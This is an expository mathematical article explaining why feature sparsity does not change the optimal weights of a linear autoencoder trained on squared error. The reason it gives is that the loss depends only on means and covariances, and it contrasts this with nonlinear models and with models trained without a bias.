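# Why feature sparsity cannot matter to a purely linear model

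## The linear model, its features and its loss

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the input from them. In a linear autoencoder, both steps are matrix multiplications, usually with a constant vector added at the end. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, use the linear version mostly as a baseline. They suspect that a layer of a real network often represents more separate properties of its input than the layer has neurons, and they want to know what makes that possible.

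A linear autoencoder gains nothing from the rarity of its features. Rarity is the usual explanation for why a network can overlap the representations of different features. Most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most patches of a photograph do not contain a dog's head. If two such properties each occur independently in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only one input out of 10,000, so it seems that a network could overlap them with almost no interference. This argument does not depend on whether the network is linear.

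The puzzle goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study by Elhage, Hume and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic. They trained very small networks on synthetic data. One version was linear, and the other added a ReLU to the output, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. The ReLU model's behaviour changed drastically as the features became rarer. They remarked that the linear model's solution, if optimized well enough, does not depend on the sparsity level. Elsewhere they give two reasons why rare features can share space with little harm: they are seldom active to interfere with each other, and a nonlinear function can filter out small noise. If the first reason were enough by itself, the linear model should benefit from sparsity too.

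### The data

Here, a *feature* is one coordinate $x_i$ of the input vector $x$, and it represents one property of the data. Elhage and colleagues treat $x$ as the activations of an imagined larger network with a separate neuron for every property, such as floppy ears. Nobody has the true list of features for a real network, so they generated synthetic data with three traits they believed real features have: each feature is usually absent, there are many more features than neurons, and some features matter more than others.

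Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the *sparsity*, and otherwise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The *activation probability*, $p = 1 - S$, is the chance that the feature is non-zero. In most experiments all features have the same $S$, and in the basic ones the features are independent. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, equivalently write each feature as the product of a coin flip, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and a uniform draw. One of their models has 512 features with $p = 4.5\%$, so a typical input has about 23 non-zero features.

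Elhage and colleagues admit that the uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice, and later work varies it. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) lets active features take values symmetric around zero, which removes the need for a bias.

The word "sparsity" can mislead because in compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers sparse signals from few measurements, a vector's sparsity is the number of its non-zero entries. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, note with regret that under this convention a vector is more sparse when its sparsity is smaller. Here, $S$ increases as features become rarer, so $S = 0$ means dense features and $S$ near 1 means rare ones.

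### The model and the loss

The linear model has one weight matrix $W$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $n$ is the number of features and $m$, the number of hidden dimensions, is smaller:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = W^\top h + b = W^\top W x + b.$$

The column $W_i$ is the *feature direction* of feature $i$. Since $h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots + x_n W_n$, switching on feature $i$ adds $x_i W_i$ to the hidden vector. The ReLU model, $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, differs from the linear model only in the last step, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the ReLU.

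Using $W^\top$ to decode what $W$ encoded is called *tied weights*. If the columns of $W$ were orthonormal, $W^\top$ would undo the encoding exactly. This is the ideal behind the design, though it is impossible with more columns than dimensions. Tying also gives each feature a single hidden direction, used for both encoding and decoding. Cowsik and colleagues instead train two separate matrices. The object of interest is then the *reconstruction matrix* $M$, the decoder times the encoder, which equals $W^\top W$ when the weights are tied.

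Training minimizes a weighted squared error,

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. The weight $I_i$ is the *importance* of feature $i$. It belongs to the loss and has nothing to do with how often the feature occurs: a feature can be rare and important, or common and nearly worthless. In the first experiments of Elhage and colleagues, with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, $I_i = 0.7^i$, so an error on the last feature costs about a thousandth of what the same error costs on the first.

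The bias $b$ has a modest job in the linear model. For any given $W$, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out, the best choice is $b = (I - W^\top W)\,\mathbb{E}[x]$, with $I$ here the identity matrix. For a feature that the model does not store at all, this comes to the feature's average value. The model guesses the mean, because it has nothing better to go on. With the toy data the mean is $p/2$, so at $p = 0.1$ the guess is 0.05. For a feature stored perfectly and alone, the best bias is zero. (In the ReLU model the bias has a second use, since a negative bias can push small unwanted outputs below zero, where the ReLU deletes them.)

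### Reading $W^\top W$

Written out for a single feature, the reconstruction is

$$x'_i = \lVert W_i\rVert^2\, x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i .$$

The first term is the signal, feature $i$ scaled by the squared length of its direction. The sum is *interference*, the effect of the other features on the reconstruction of feature $i$. Feature $j$ contributes to it exactly when the directions $W_i$ and $W_j$ are not at right angles and $x_j$ is not zero. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it cross-talk, a term from engineering.

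All these coefficients sit in the $n \times n$ matrix $W^\top W$. The diagonal entry $\lVert W_i\rVert^2$ measures how strongly the model stores feature $i$. It is 1 when the feature is fully stored and 0 when it is dropped. The off-diagonal entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the overlap $W_i \cdot W_j$. If it is zero, neither feature affects the other's output. If it is negative, feature $j$ lowers the output for feature $i$ when active.

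Two ways of fitting three features into two dimensions show what to look for. The first gives features 1 and 2 a dimension each and drops feature 3:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The other spreads three directions evenly around a circle, 120° apart:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

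The diagonal entries are now all 1, so the model represents all three features, and every off-diagonal entry is $-\tfrac12$. With no bias and feature 1 alone as input, $x = (1, 0, 0)$, the first arrangement returns $(1, 0, 0)$. The triangle returns $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, which is correct for feature 1 but nonzero for the two absent features. With feature 3 alone as input, the first arrangement returns $(0, 0, 0)$, while the triangle returns $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 1)$.

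Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same triangle to store colours, with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red, $(\tfrac13, 0, 0)$, and a salmon, $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$, land on the same point of the plane, so no decoder can tell them apart. But if every colour in the data mixes at most two of the three primaries, the salmon never occurs and each point determines its colour. Sparsity therefore makes the compressed vector more informative, but the rule that recovers the colour is nonlinear.

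One reason to look at $W^\top W$ rather than $W$ is that the hidden coordinates have no meaning on their own. If two features are stored on two separate neurons and the hidden space is rotated by 45°, each neuron then responds to both features, as Shi and colleagues illustrate. The rotation keeps the feature directions at right angles, loses no information and leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged.

*Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles. The triangle is an example, but the first arrangement isn't, since it stores only two features. Elhage and colleagues also offer a quick test, that a representation is in superposition if $W^\top W$ is not invertible. But the full matrix is never invertible when $m$ is smaller than $n$, even when it is the one with a zero in its corner, so the test only works after deleting the features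 that the model dropped.

Prieto and colleagues add a decoding condition to the geometric one. They define a set of features as being in superposition if each feature overlaps with some other in the set and some decoder can recover each of them to within a stated tolerance. It is easy to fit fifty directions in a plane but hard to recover the fifty values, and how accurately they can be recovered depends on which decoders one allows.

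### Variance, covariance and rank

The *variance* of a feature is the average squared distance from its mean. For the toy data it is $p/3 - p^2/4$, which is about 0.031 at $p = 0.1$ and about 0.083 for a feature that is always active. The *covariance* of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the features tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. Features with zero covariance are *uncorrelated*, which is weaker than independence because two features can depend on each other and still have deviations whose products average to zero. The *covariance matrix* $\Sigma$ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else.

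The *rank* of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a combination of the others. Take two toy features with $p = 0.1$. If they are independent, their covariance matrix is the left one below. If the second is always an exact copy of the first, it is the right one:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.031 & 0\\ 0 & 0.031\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.031 & 0.031\\ 0.031 & 0.031\end{pmatrix}$$

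The left matrix has rank 2. The right matrix has rank 1 because its second column repeats its first, so a single hidden number is enough to represent both features.

Rank also limits the model. The decoder receives only $m$ hidden numbers, so the reconstruction matrix has rank at most $m$, whether or not the weights are tied. Perfect reconstruction of every input would need $W^\top W$ to be the $n \times n$ identity matrix, which has rank $n$, so it is impossible when $m < n$. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner point out that if features don't overlap, so that $W^\top W$ is diagonal, at most $m$ of its diagonal entries can be non-zero. Keeping any more features requires non-zero entries off the diagonal. Every model of this kind therefore has to trade dropped features against interference, and the intuition about rarity amounts to a prediction that interference adds less to the loss, relative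 to dropping features, as $p$ falls.

### The claim

The prediction fails for the linear model. For fixed $n$, $m$ and importances, if two distributions of $x$ have the same means and covariance matrix, every choice of $W$ and $b$ gives the same expected loss on both, because the expected squared error of a linear map depends on the data only through those quantities. The same choices are therefore best for both, even if the features are almost always zero in one distribution and never zero in the other. For example, a toy feature with $p = 0.1$ has mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.176. If all the features were replaced with independent draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the linear model's best weights and its loss would not change.

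Sparsity still has some effect on the linear model. Lowering a shared $p$ for all the toy features lowers their means and multiplies their variances by a common factor, which is below 1 if $p$ starts at 2/3 or less (the variance peaks there). The bias for a dropped feature moves with the mean, and the loss scales with the variances. But the best $W$ does not change, because multiplying the whole covariance matrix by a constant multiplies the loss of every candidate $W$ (each with its best bias) by that constant. The remark by Elhage and colleagues holds in this sense. Making just one feature rarer can change the best $W$. If its $p$ starts at 2/3 or less, its variance falls relative to the others, and it may lose its place in the hidden space, but a dense feature with the same small variance would lose it too.

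## Squared error sees only means and covariances

The argument needs four premises:

1. The reconstruction is a linear function of the input plus a constant, $x' = Mx + b$.
2. The loss adds up the squared errors on all the outputs, with weights $I_i$ that are the same for every input.
3. The two data sets under comparison, one sparse and one dense, have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
4. Training is free to choose the bias $b$.

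The features must have finite variances, which is true of the toy data because its values lie between 0 and 1. The features don't have to be independent, and nothing has to be Gaussian (normally distributed).

In the premise about the loss, "all the outputs" includes the outputs for features that are absent from the input, where the right answer is zero. Fixed weights also rule out a loss that weights an error on a feature more heavily when that feature is present. Such a loss would depend directly on which entries of $x$ are zero, and the last step of the derivation below would fail.

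### The derivation

Write $\mathbf 1$ for the identity matrix, to keep it apart from the importances, and $\mu$ for the vector of feature means. The error on one input is

$$x - x' = (\mathbf 1 - M)\,x - b.$$

Look at a single output. Its error varies from input to input, and the average square of any varying quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean. Adding a constant shifts the mean and leaves the variance alone. So the bias on that output can change only the squared mean, and the best it can do is bring the mean error to zero. For all the outputs together this gives

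$$b = (\mathbf 1 - M)\,\mu,$$

which is the formula that Prieto and colleagues state for tied weights, now for any $M$. The importances have dropped out, because each output has a bias of its own and adjusting one costs the others nothing.

Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) get the same result in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* by setting a derivative to zero. They start from a model with two biases, one added to the hidden vector and one to the output. The hidden bias is redundant because the decoder turns it into a constant added to the output, which the output bias could supply by itself.

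With the best bias in place, the error becomes $(\mathbf 1 - M)(x - \mu)$. The model now works on deviations from the mean, exactly as if someone had subtracted the means from the data beforehand and left the bias out. Since $M$ is a constant, it comes outside the average, and the matrix of average products of errors is

$$\mathbb E\big[(x-x')(x-x')^\top\big] = (\mathbf 1 - M)\,\Sigma\,(\mathbf 1 - M)^\top .$$

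The $i$-th diagonal entry of this matrix is the mean squared error on output $i$. The loss multiplies that entry by $I_i$ and adds up the results. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of importances, and $\operatorname{tr}$ (the trace) stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, then

$$L = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(D\,(\mathbf 1 - M)\,\Sigma\,(\mathbf 1 - M)^\top\big).$$

This formula depends on the data only through $\Sigma$, so the activation probability affects it only by changing the variances and covariances.

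When the features are uncorrelated and feature $j$ has variance $v_j$, the formula written out is

$$L = \sum_i I_i\Big[(1 - M_{ii})^2\, v_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}^2\, v_j\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket is the error from storing feature $i$ too weakly or too strongly, and the sum is the error from interference on its output. With tied weights and all variances equal to 1, this is the loss formula that Elhage and colleagues give for the linear model. They adapted it from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studies how gradient descent trains networks made only of linear layers. They mention in a footnote that they left $x$ Gaussian. The toy data are far from Gaussian, but this doesn't affect the formula, because any uncorrelated features with unit variance produce the same expression, however sparse they are.

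If two data sets have the same $\Sigma$, every $M$ has the same loss on both when the bias is optimal for that $M$, so the same $M$ is best for both. Identifying that $M$ takes a separate argument. If the means also agree, the losses are equal for every choice of weights and bias, because a suboptimal bias only adds the squared mean errors, weighted by importance.

Equal losses everywhere also imply equal gradients. With tied weights and the best bias, the gradient is

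$$\nabla_W L = -2\,W\big[D(\mathbf 1 - M)\Sigma + \Sigma(\mathbf 1 - M)D\big], \qquad M = W^\top W,$$

and again the data appear only as $\Sigma$. So when means and covariances both match, a training run that follows the exact average gradient takes the same path on the two data sets, step for step, from the same starting weights. Runs on small random batches match only on average.

### A sparse and a dense feature with the same variance

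A fair comparison of sparse and dense features changes the sparsity while holding the variance fixed. For example, let the dense feature be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the sparse feature be zero with probability $1-p$, and otherwise $+1/\sqrt p$ or $-1/\sqrt p$ with equal probability. Its mean is 0, and its variance is $p \times 1/p = 1$ for every $p$, because a rarer feature is larger when it does occur.

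| | Dense feature | Sparse feature, $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Gaussian | ±10 in 1% of inputs, otherwise 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth moment, $\mathbb E[x^4]$ | 3 | 100 |

The two features are easy to tell apart by looking at samples. The fourth moment of the sparse feature is $p \times 1/p^2 = 1/p$, which exceeds the Gaussian's 3 when $p$ is below one third and grows without limit as the feature becomes rarer.

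For a data set of independent features of either kind, $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. The triangle arrangement stores three features in two dimensions at 120° to each other. Its $\mathbf 1 - M$ has zeros on the diagonal and $\tfrac12$ everywhere else, so each output has a mean squared error of $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$. With importances of 1, the total loss is 1.5 for both the Gaussian features and the features that are absent 99% of the time.

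Now consider data in which every input contains exactly one of the three features, picked at random, with value $+\sqrt3$ or $-\sqrt3$. No two features ever occur together, which makes the data as favourable to sharing space as possible. Each feature has mean zero and variance $\tfrac13 \times 3 = 1$. The product of any two features is always zero, so their covariances are zero and $\Sigma$ is again the identity matrix. When feature 1 is $\sqrt3$, the triangle returns $(\sqrt3, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The squared errors are $0$, $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac34$, which add up to 1.5. This total is the same for every input, whereas for the Gaussian data it is 1.5 only on average. The loss depends only on the average, so it is the same for both datasets.

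The algebraic reason is a matter of degree. The output of a linear model contains $x$ to the first power, so the squared error contains nothing beyond second powers and products of two features, and averages of those are means, variances and covariances. For a fourth moment to enter, something has to raise the degree. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analyse a family of models that does this in a controlled way. They raise each output to an odd power $k$, so that $k = 1$ is the linear model. For features that don't overlap, storing feature $i$ with strength $a = \lVert W_i\rVert^2$ lowers the loss by

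$$p\,\big(2\,\mathbb E[\xi^{k+1}]\,a^{k} - \mathbb E[\xi^{2k}]\,a^{2k}\big),$$

where $\xi$ is the value of a feature when it is active. Cubing the output ($k = 3$) brings in the fourth and sixth moments. At $k = 1$ only the second moment is left.

The gap between 3 and 100 is irrelevant to a linear model, but it matters a good deal elsewhere. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) studied a toy model in which neurons can become polysemantic, meaning that one neuron represents a mixture of unrelated features. They found more polysemanticity when the inputs were sparser or had higher kurtosis. Kurtosis is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, so it is 3 and 100 for the matched pair.

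#### The same comparison with nonlinear networks

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, made this kind of comparison with a nonlinear network. They remark that the training of even a deep linear network depends only on the first two moments of the data. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons to sort synthetic images into two classes, which differed in the distance over which pixels were correlated. The images had sharp edges. As a control, they drew images from Gaussian distributions with the same covariance as each class, and these were blurry.

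The network's accuracy was over 98% on the sharp images and slightly lower on the blurry ones. About half the neurons learned weights concentrated on one small patch of the image when the images were sharp, but none did when they were blurry, and the weights instead spread over the whole image in wave patterns. Since the covariances were equal by construction, the difference in weights must come from higher moments, which only a nonlinear network can use.

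Moments beyond the second never affect how a linear model trains on squared error, and they may not affect a nonlinear network early in training either. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained one version of an image classifier on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and another on a Gaussian imitation that matched only the mean and covariance of each class. Both versions were equally accurate on the real photographs for about the first 50 training steps, after which the version trained on real photographs pulled ahead. The paper explains why in a simplified case with a single neuron. When the neuron's activation function is expanded in powers of its input, the lowest-order terms of the weight update contain only means and second moments, and the fourth moment appears at third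 order.

In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) designed data with structure that linear models would miss. (PCA, or principal component analysis, is the standard statistical method for finding the directions along which data vary most.) Two hidden random numbers push each input along two fixed directions. The numbers depend on each other, but their product averages to zero. A matrix also shrinks the data along the second direction to cancel exactly the variance that the second number adds, so the second direction leaves no trace in the covariance.

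A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit lines up with the first direction and has no more than a chance overlap with the second. An autoencoder with a suitable nonlinearity learns both, but the linear one still reconstructs new data with smaller squared error. The linear autoencoder misses the second direction because finding it would not reduce its squared error, not because optimization failed.

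### Untied weights, more layers and weight decay

The derivation never used $M = W^\top W$. The architecture determines only which matrices $M$ are available. With tied weights, $M$ can be any symmetric matrix of rank at most $m$ with no negative eigenvalues, while a separate encoder and decoder allow any matrix of rank at most $m$. In either case, each available $M$ has the same loss on both data sets, so the best available $M$ is the same for both.

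Untying the encoder and decoder adds some redundancy. As Kunin and colleagues point out, multiplying the encoder by any invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse leaves their product unchanged. The hidden directions of a trained model therefore depend partly on where training started, whether the data is sparse or dense.

Stacking more linear layers changes little. A product of five matrices is still a matrix, and biases between the layers fold into the output bias just as the hidden bias did. One could object that sparsity might still affect the outcome through training, because depth makes *training* nonlinear. Saxe and colleagues show that deep linear networks can sit on long plateaus and then improve abruptly, much as ordinary deep networks do.

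Adding layers to a linear network doesn't make feature sparsity matter, because the nonlinearity is in the weights and the data still enter in the same way. Saxe and colleagues give the gradient for a linear network of any depth. Each layer's gradient contains the product of the other layers' weights and two matrices computed from the data, which are the second moments of the inputs and the average products of inputs and targets. In an autoencoder the targets are the inputs, so the two matrices are the same. Two data sets with the same matrices produce the same plateaus and sudden drops in the loss, at the same times.

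*Weight decay* adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, to keep the weights small. Because the penalty does not depend on the data, sparse and dense data with the same covariance still have equal losses after it is added, and therefore the same best weights. The same is true of any other penalty that depends only on the weights.

Weight decay, however, makes the overall *size* of the variances matter, which could mislead an experimenter. Kunin and colleagues work out the best solution for an encoder and a decoder with separate weights, both under weight decay. Training makes the two matrices transposes of each other, even though the model doesn't require it. A stored direction with variance $v$ is reconstructed with strength $1 - \lambda/v$ (for a loss averaged over the data, with importances of 1). If $v$ is no greater than $\lambda$,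 the model drops the direction, even if a hidden dimension is free.

In the toy data with $\lambda = 0.02$, a feature that gets a dimension has strength 0.81 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.35 at $p = 0.1$. At $p = 0.01$ the feature disappears because its variance has fallen to 0.0033, not because of sparsity itself. A Gaussian feature with the same variance would also disappear, whereas both features of the matched pair, with variance 1, would keep a strength of 0.98.

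### Linear models with other targets

A linear model might have to predict something other than its own input. Call the target $y$. With the best bias, the loss is

$$L = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(D\,(\Sigma_{yy} - M\Sigma_{xy} - \Sigma_{yx}M^\top + M\Sigma_{xx}M^\top)\big),$$

where $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\Sigma_{xy}$ holds the covariances between inputs and targets, $\Sigma_{yx}$ is its transpose, and $\Sigma_{yy}$ is the covariance matrix of the targets. The $\Sigma_{yy}$ term adds the same amount whatever the model does. So the best $M$ depends on the input covariances and the input-target covariances only.

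Ingrosso and Goldt's image task is an extreme example. Both classes of images have zero mean, so the pixels have zero covariance with the class label. A linear network trained on this task with squared error would minimize its loss by outputting the same constant for every image.

Matching the input covariances is enough when the target is a linear function of $x$, say $y = Ax$, because $\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xx}A^\top$ then matches too. It is not enough for a nonlinear target such as $y = x^3$. The covariance between input and target is then the fourth moment, $\mathbb E[x \cdot x^3]$, which for the matched pair is 3 for the dense feature and 100 for the sparse one, so the best linear predictions are $3x$ and $100x$. The prediction is exact for the sparse feature, because $x^3 = 100x$ at each of its three values, 0 and ±10. For the dense feature, the best linear prediction has a mean squared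 error of 6.

Sparsity matters a great deal to this purely linear model. The example is consistent with the argument, because the two problems have different input-target covariances. The target is a nonlinear function of the input, so the input-target covariance depends on the fourth moment, and a linear model can use that covariance. A model that reconstructs its own input has no nonlinear target.

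### Telling sparsity apart from variance

In most experiments sparsity and variance change together. In the toy data, lowering a shared $p$ from 0.5 to 0.01 takes the variance of every feature from 0.104 to 0.0033, and the loss of every $M$ falls by the same factor, about 31. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner have this in an especially clean form for their symmetric data, where the whole effect of $p$ on the linear model is a single factor in front:

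$$L = p\;\mathbb E[\xi^2]\,\operatorname{tr}\!\big((\mathbf 1 - W^\top W)^2\big).$$

The loss falls with sparsity because there is less to reconstruct, not because the model has become better at reconstruction. A model that ignored its input and always returned the mean would improve by the same factor. Elhage and colleagues warn about comparisons of this sort in a footnote, because changing the sparsity changes the task. A fairer measure divides each feature's error by its variance, as Prieto and colleagues do when they define how well a decoder recovers a feature. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives a score of 0 for a feature that a linear model drops and 1 for a feature that it stores perfectly, at any $p$.

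In the toy data, a feature with $p = 1$, which is never absent, has the same variance as one with $p = 1/3$. Both have variance $1/12$, because the variance $p/3 - p^2/4$ is symmetric around its peak at $p = 2/3$. Their means differ ($1/2$ and $1/6$), but the bias corrects for this. A linear model with a bias therefore has the same best weights and the same loss on data with no sparsity as on data where two thirds of all entries are zero.

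Things change when the features have different activation probabilities. For uncorrelated features, what counts in the competition for hidden dimensions is importance times variance, since that is the loss the model avoids by storing the feature perfectly and alone. Suppose that two features compete for one dimension:

| | Importance | $p$ | Variance | Importance × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
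| Feature A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Feature B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.052 |

The model stores B even though A is twice as important, because A's variance is too low. A's rarity matters in this data set only because it lowers that variance. If A instead takes values between 0 and 1.4 when it is active, still in only 10% of inputs, its variance rises to 0.060, as does its importance times its variance, and the model stores A instead of B. If the original A is replaced with a Gaussian feature that is never zero but has the same variance, 0.031, the model still stores B.

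Rarity doesn't always count against a feature. If A and B are equally important, with $p = 1$ for A and $p = 0.5$ for B, their variances are 0.083 and 0.104, so the model represents B in preference to A even though B is absent half the time.

### What changes without a bias

If features are never negative, removing the free bias is enough to make sparsity matter, even though that premise looks more like a technicality than the other three.

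With $b$ fixed at zero, the error is $(\mathbf 1 - M)x$, and the same steps as before lead to

$$L = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(D\,(\mathbf 1 - M)\,\mathbb E[xx^\top]\,(\mathbf 1 - M)^\top\big), \qquad \mathbb E[xx^\top] = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top .$$

The argument now requires two data sets to have the same second-moment matrix $\mathbb E[xx^\top]$ instead of the same covariance. The Gaussian feature and its sparse partner still meet this requirement because their means are zero, but the toy features with $p = 1$ and $p = 1/3$ no longer do.

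For independent toy features with a common $p$, the diagonal entries of the second-moment matrix are $p/3$ and all the others are $p^2/4$. These shrink at different rates as $p$ falls, so the matrix changes in shape as well as in size. The ratio of an off-diagonal entry to a diagonal one is $3p/4$. Another way to measure the shape is to compare the mean square of the data along the direction of $\mu$, in which all features are equal, with the mean square along any direction at right angles to it. The last column does so for 20 features:

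| $p$ | Diagonal entry | Off-diagonal entry | Mean square along $\mu$, relative to other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 61 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0333 | 0.0025 | 2.6 times |
| 0.01 | 0.00333 | 0.000025 | 1.15 times |

When the features are dense, a linear model without a bias can greatly reduce its squared error by using a hidden dimension to represent the average input, which is a mixture of all the features. That dimension in effect replaces the missing bias. As the features get rarer, their means shrink faster than their standard deviations, so representing the average input becomes less useful.

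Sparsity can influence a linear model, but it makes overlapping directions less worthwhile, which is the opposite of what the intuition about rarity predicts. Take two equally important toy features and one hidden dimension, without a bias. The model can store feature 1 and drop feature 2, or it can store both along the same direction, with every entry of $M$ equal to $\tfrac12$, so that each output is the average of the two inputs. At $p = 1$, storing one feature gives a loss of 0.333 and sharing gives 0.083. Sharing does much better because both features are always positive, so their average is a decent guess for each. At $p = 0.01$ the losses are 0.00333 and 0.00331, so sharing has almost no advantage.

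The same problem arises in PCA, where people often forget to subtract the means from the data first. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, study the effect of skipping this step. Many people assume that the first component of uncentred data is just the mean, so that keeping one extra component makes up for not centring. Kim and You show that this is roughly right if the mean is large enough. The squared length of the mean vector has to exceed the difference between the largest and smallest variance along any direction, divided by a number that depends on how close a match one wants. For independent toy features with a common $p$, that difference is zero, so the assumption holds exactly at every $p$. With unequal variances it can fail, and a small mean then tilts the components without any one of them matching it. On a classic data set of measurements of 150 iris flowers,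 Kim and You found that the results with and without centring looked very similar, but most of the points had visibly moved.

According to *Covariance matrix preparation for quantum principal component analysis* (2022), PCA without centring is equivalent to ordinary PCA on a symmetrized data set, which contains $-x$ along with every $x$. The same idea applies to a linear model without a bias. Its error on $-x$ is minus its error on $x$, so adding the mirror images does not change the average squared error of any $M$. The enlarged data set has mean zero, and its covariance matrix is the second-moment matrix of the original. A feature that was always between 0 and 1 now ranges from −1 to 1, and two features that were always positive are now both positive half the time and both negative the other half. This strong correlation comes entirely from the means. Subtracting the means from the data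 before training removes it, so the loss again depends only on $\Sigma$.

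## Why the best linear solution keeps the top features at right angles

For uncorrelated features, the best reconstruction matrix $M$ has a 1 on the diagonal for each of the $m$ features with the highest importance times variance, $I_i v_i$, and a 0 everywhere else. With tied weights, the model therefore gives these top $m$ features directions of length 1 at right angles to each other and drops all the others.

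### From a loss to a distance

Suppose that every importance and every variance is greater than zero. With the best bias, the loss formula for uncorrelated features combines into a single sum over the entries of $M$:

$$L = \sum_{i,j} I_i\, v_j\,(\mathbf 1_{ij} - M_{ij})^2 .$$

Each diagonal entry of $M$ should ideally be 1 and each off-diagonal entry 0, and $I_i v_j$ is the price of missing that target. The price is a number for row $i$ times a number for column $j$, so its square root can go inside the bracket. Define

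$$a_i = \sqrt{I_i v_i}, \qquad A = \operatorname{diag}(a_1, \dots, a_n), \qquad B_{ij} = \sqrt{I_i v_j}\; M_{ij}.$$

The loss is then the squared distance between two matrices, the sum of their squared differences entry by entry:

$$L = \sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} - B_{ij})^2 .$$

Multiplying rows and columns by non-zero numbers doesn't change the rank of a matrix, so $B$, like $M$, has rank at most $m$. Each such $B$ comes from exactly one $M$. If the encoder and decoder are separate, training therefore amounts to finding the matrix of rank at most $m$ closest to the diagonal matrix $A$.

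This step relies on each entry's weight splitting into a row part and a column part. The review *Hankel low-rank approximation and completion in time series analysis and forecasting* (2022) includes a version of the theorem below for weights of this kind. If each entry had its own arbitrary weight, there would generally be no formula for the best matrix, and we would have to search for it step by step, for example with the method in *Weighted Low-rank Approximation via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Manifolds* (2025).

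### The Eckart–Young theorem

Any matrix is a sum of mutually orthogonal rank-1 pieces. Each piece has a size, its *singular value*. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the $m$ largest pieces and deleting the rest gives the closest matrix of rank at most $m$. The squared distance between this matrix and the original is the sum of the squared singular values of the deleted pieces.

Carl Eckart and Gale Young published the theorem in 1936, but Erhard Schmidt had already proved it in 1907, as Li and Strang note in *An elementary proof of Mirsky's low rank approximation theorem*. Their proof starts from the fact that a matrix of rank $m$ sends some mixture of any $m+1$ vectors to zero. For an autoencoder, this means that some mixture of any $m+1$ features produces only zeros in the hidden layer. In the triangle arrangement, which stores three features in two dimensions, that mixture is $(1,1,1)$,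 with all three features equal.

For a diagonal matrix with positive entries, the pieces are the diagonal entries, so the closest matrix of rank at most $m$ keeps the $m$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. This case has a short proof, which also shows why overlap does not help a linear model.

The columns of $B$ all lie in some $m$-dimensional subspace. Column $j$ of $A$ points along the $j$-th axis and has length $a_j$. Let $s_j$ be the squared length of the projection onto the subspace of a unit vector along that axis. The closest that $B$ can come to column $j$ of $A$ is a squared distance of $a_j^2(1 - s_j)$, so

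$$L \;\ge\; \sum_j a_j^2\,(1 - s_j), \qquad 0 \le s_j \le 1, \qquad \sum_j s_j = m .$$

We can think of $s_j$ as feature $j$'s share of the $m$ available dimensions. The shares add up to $m$, and no feature can use more than one whole dimension. A share $s_j$ lowers the loss by at most $a_j^2 s_j$, so half a dimension lowers it by at most half as much as a whole one. Splitting a dimension between two features therefore never lowers the loss more than giving all of it to the one with the larger $a_j^2 = I_j v_j$. The best allocation gives a whole dimension to each of the top $m$ features and nothing to the others.

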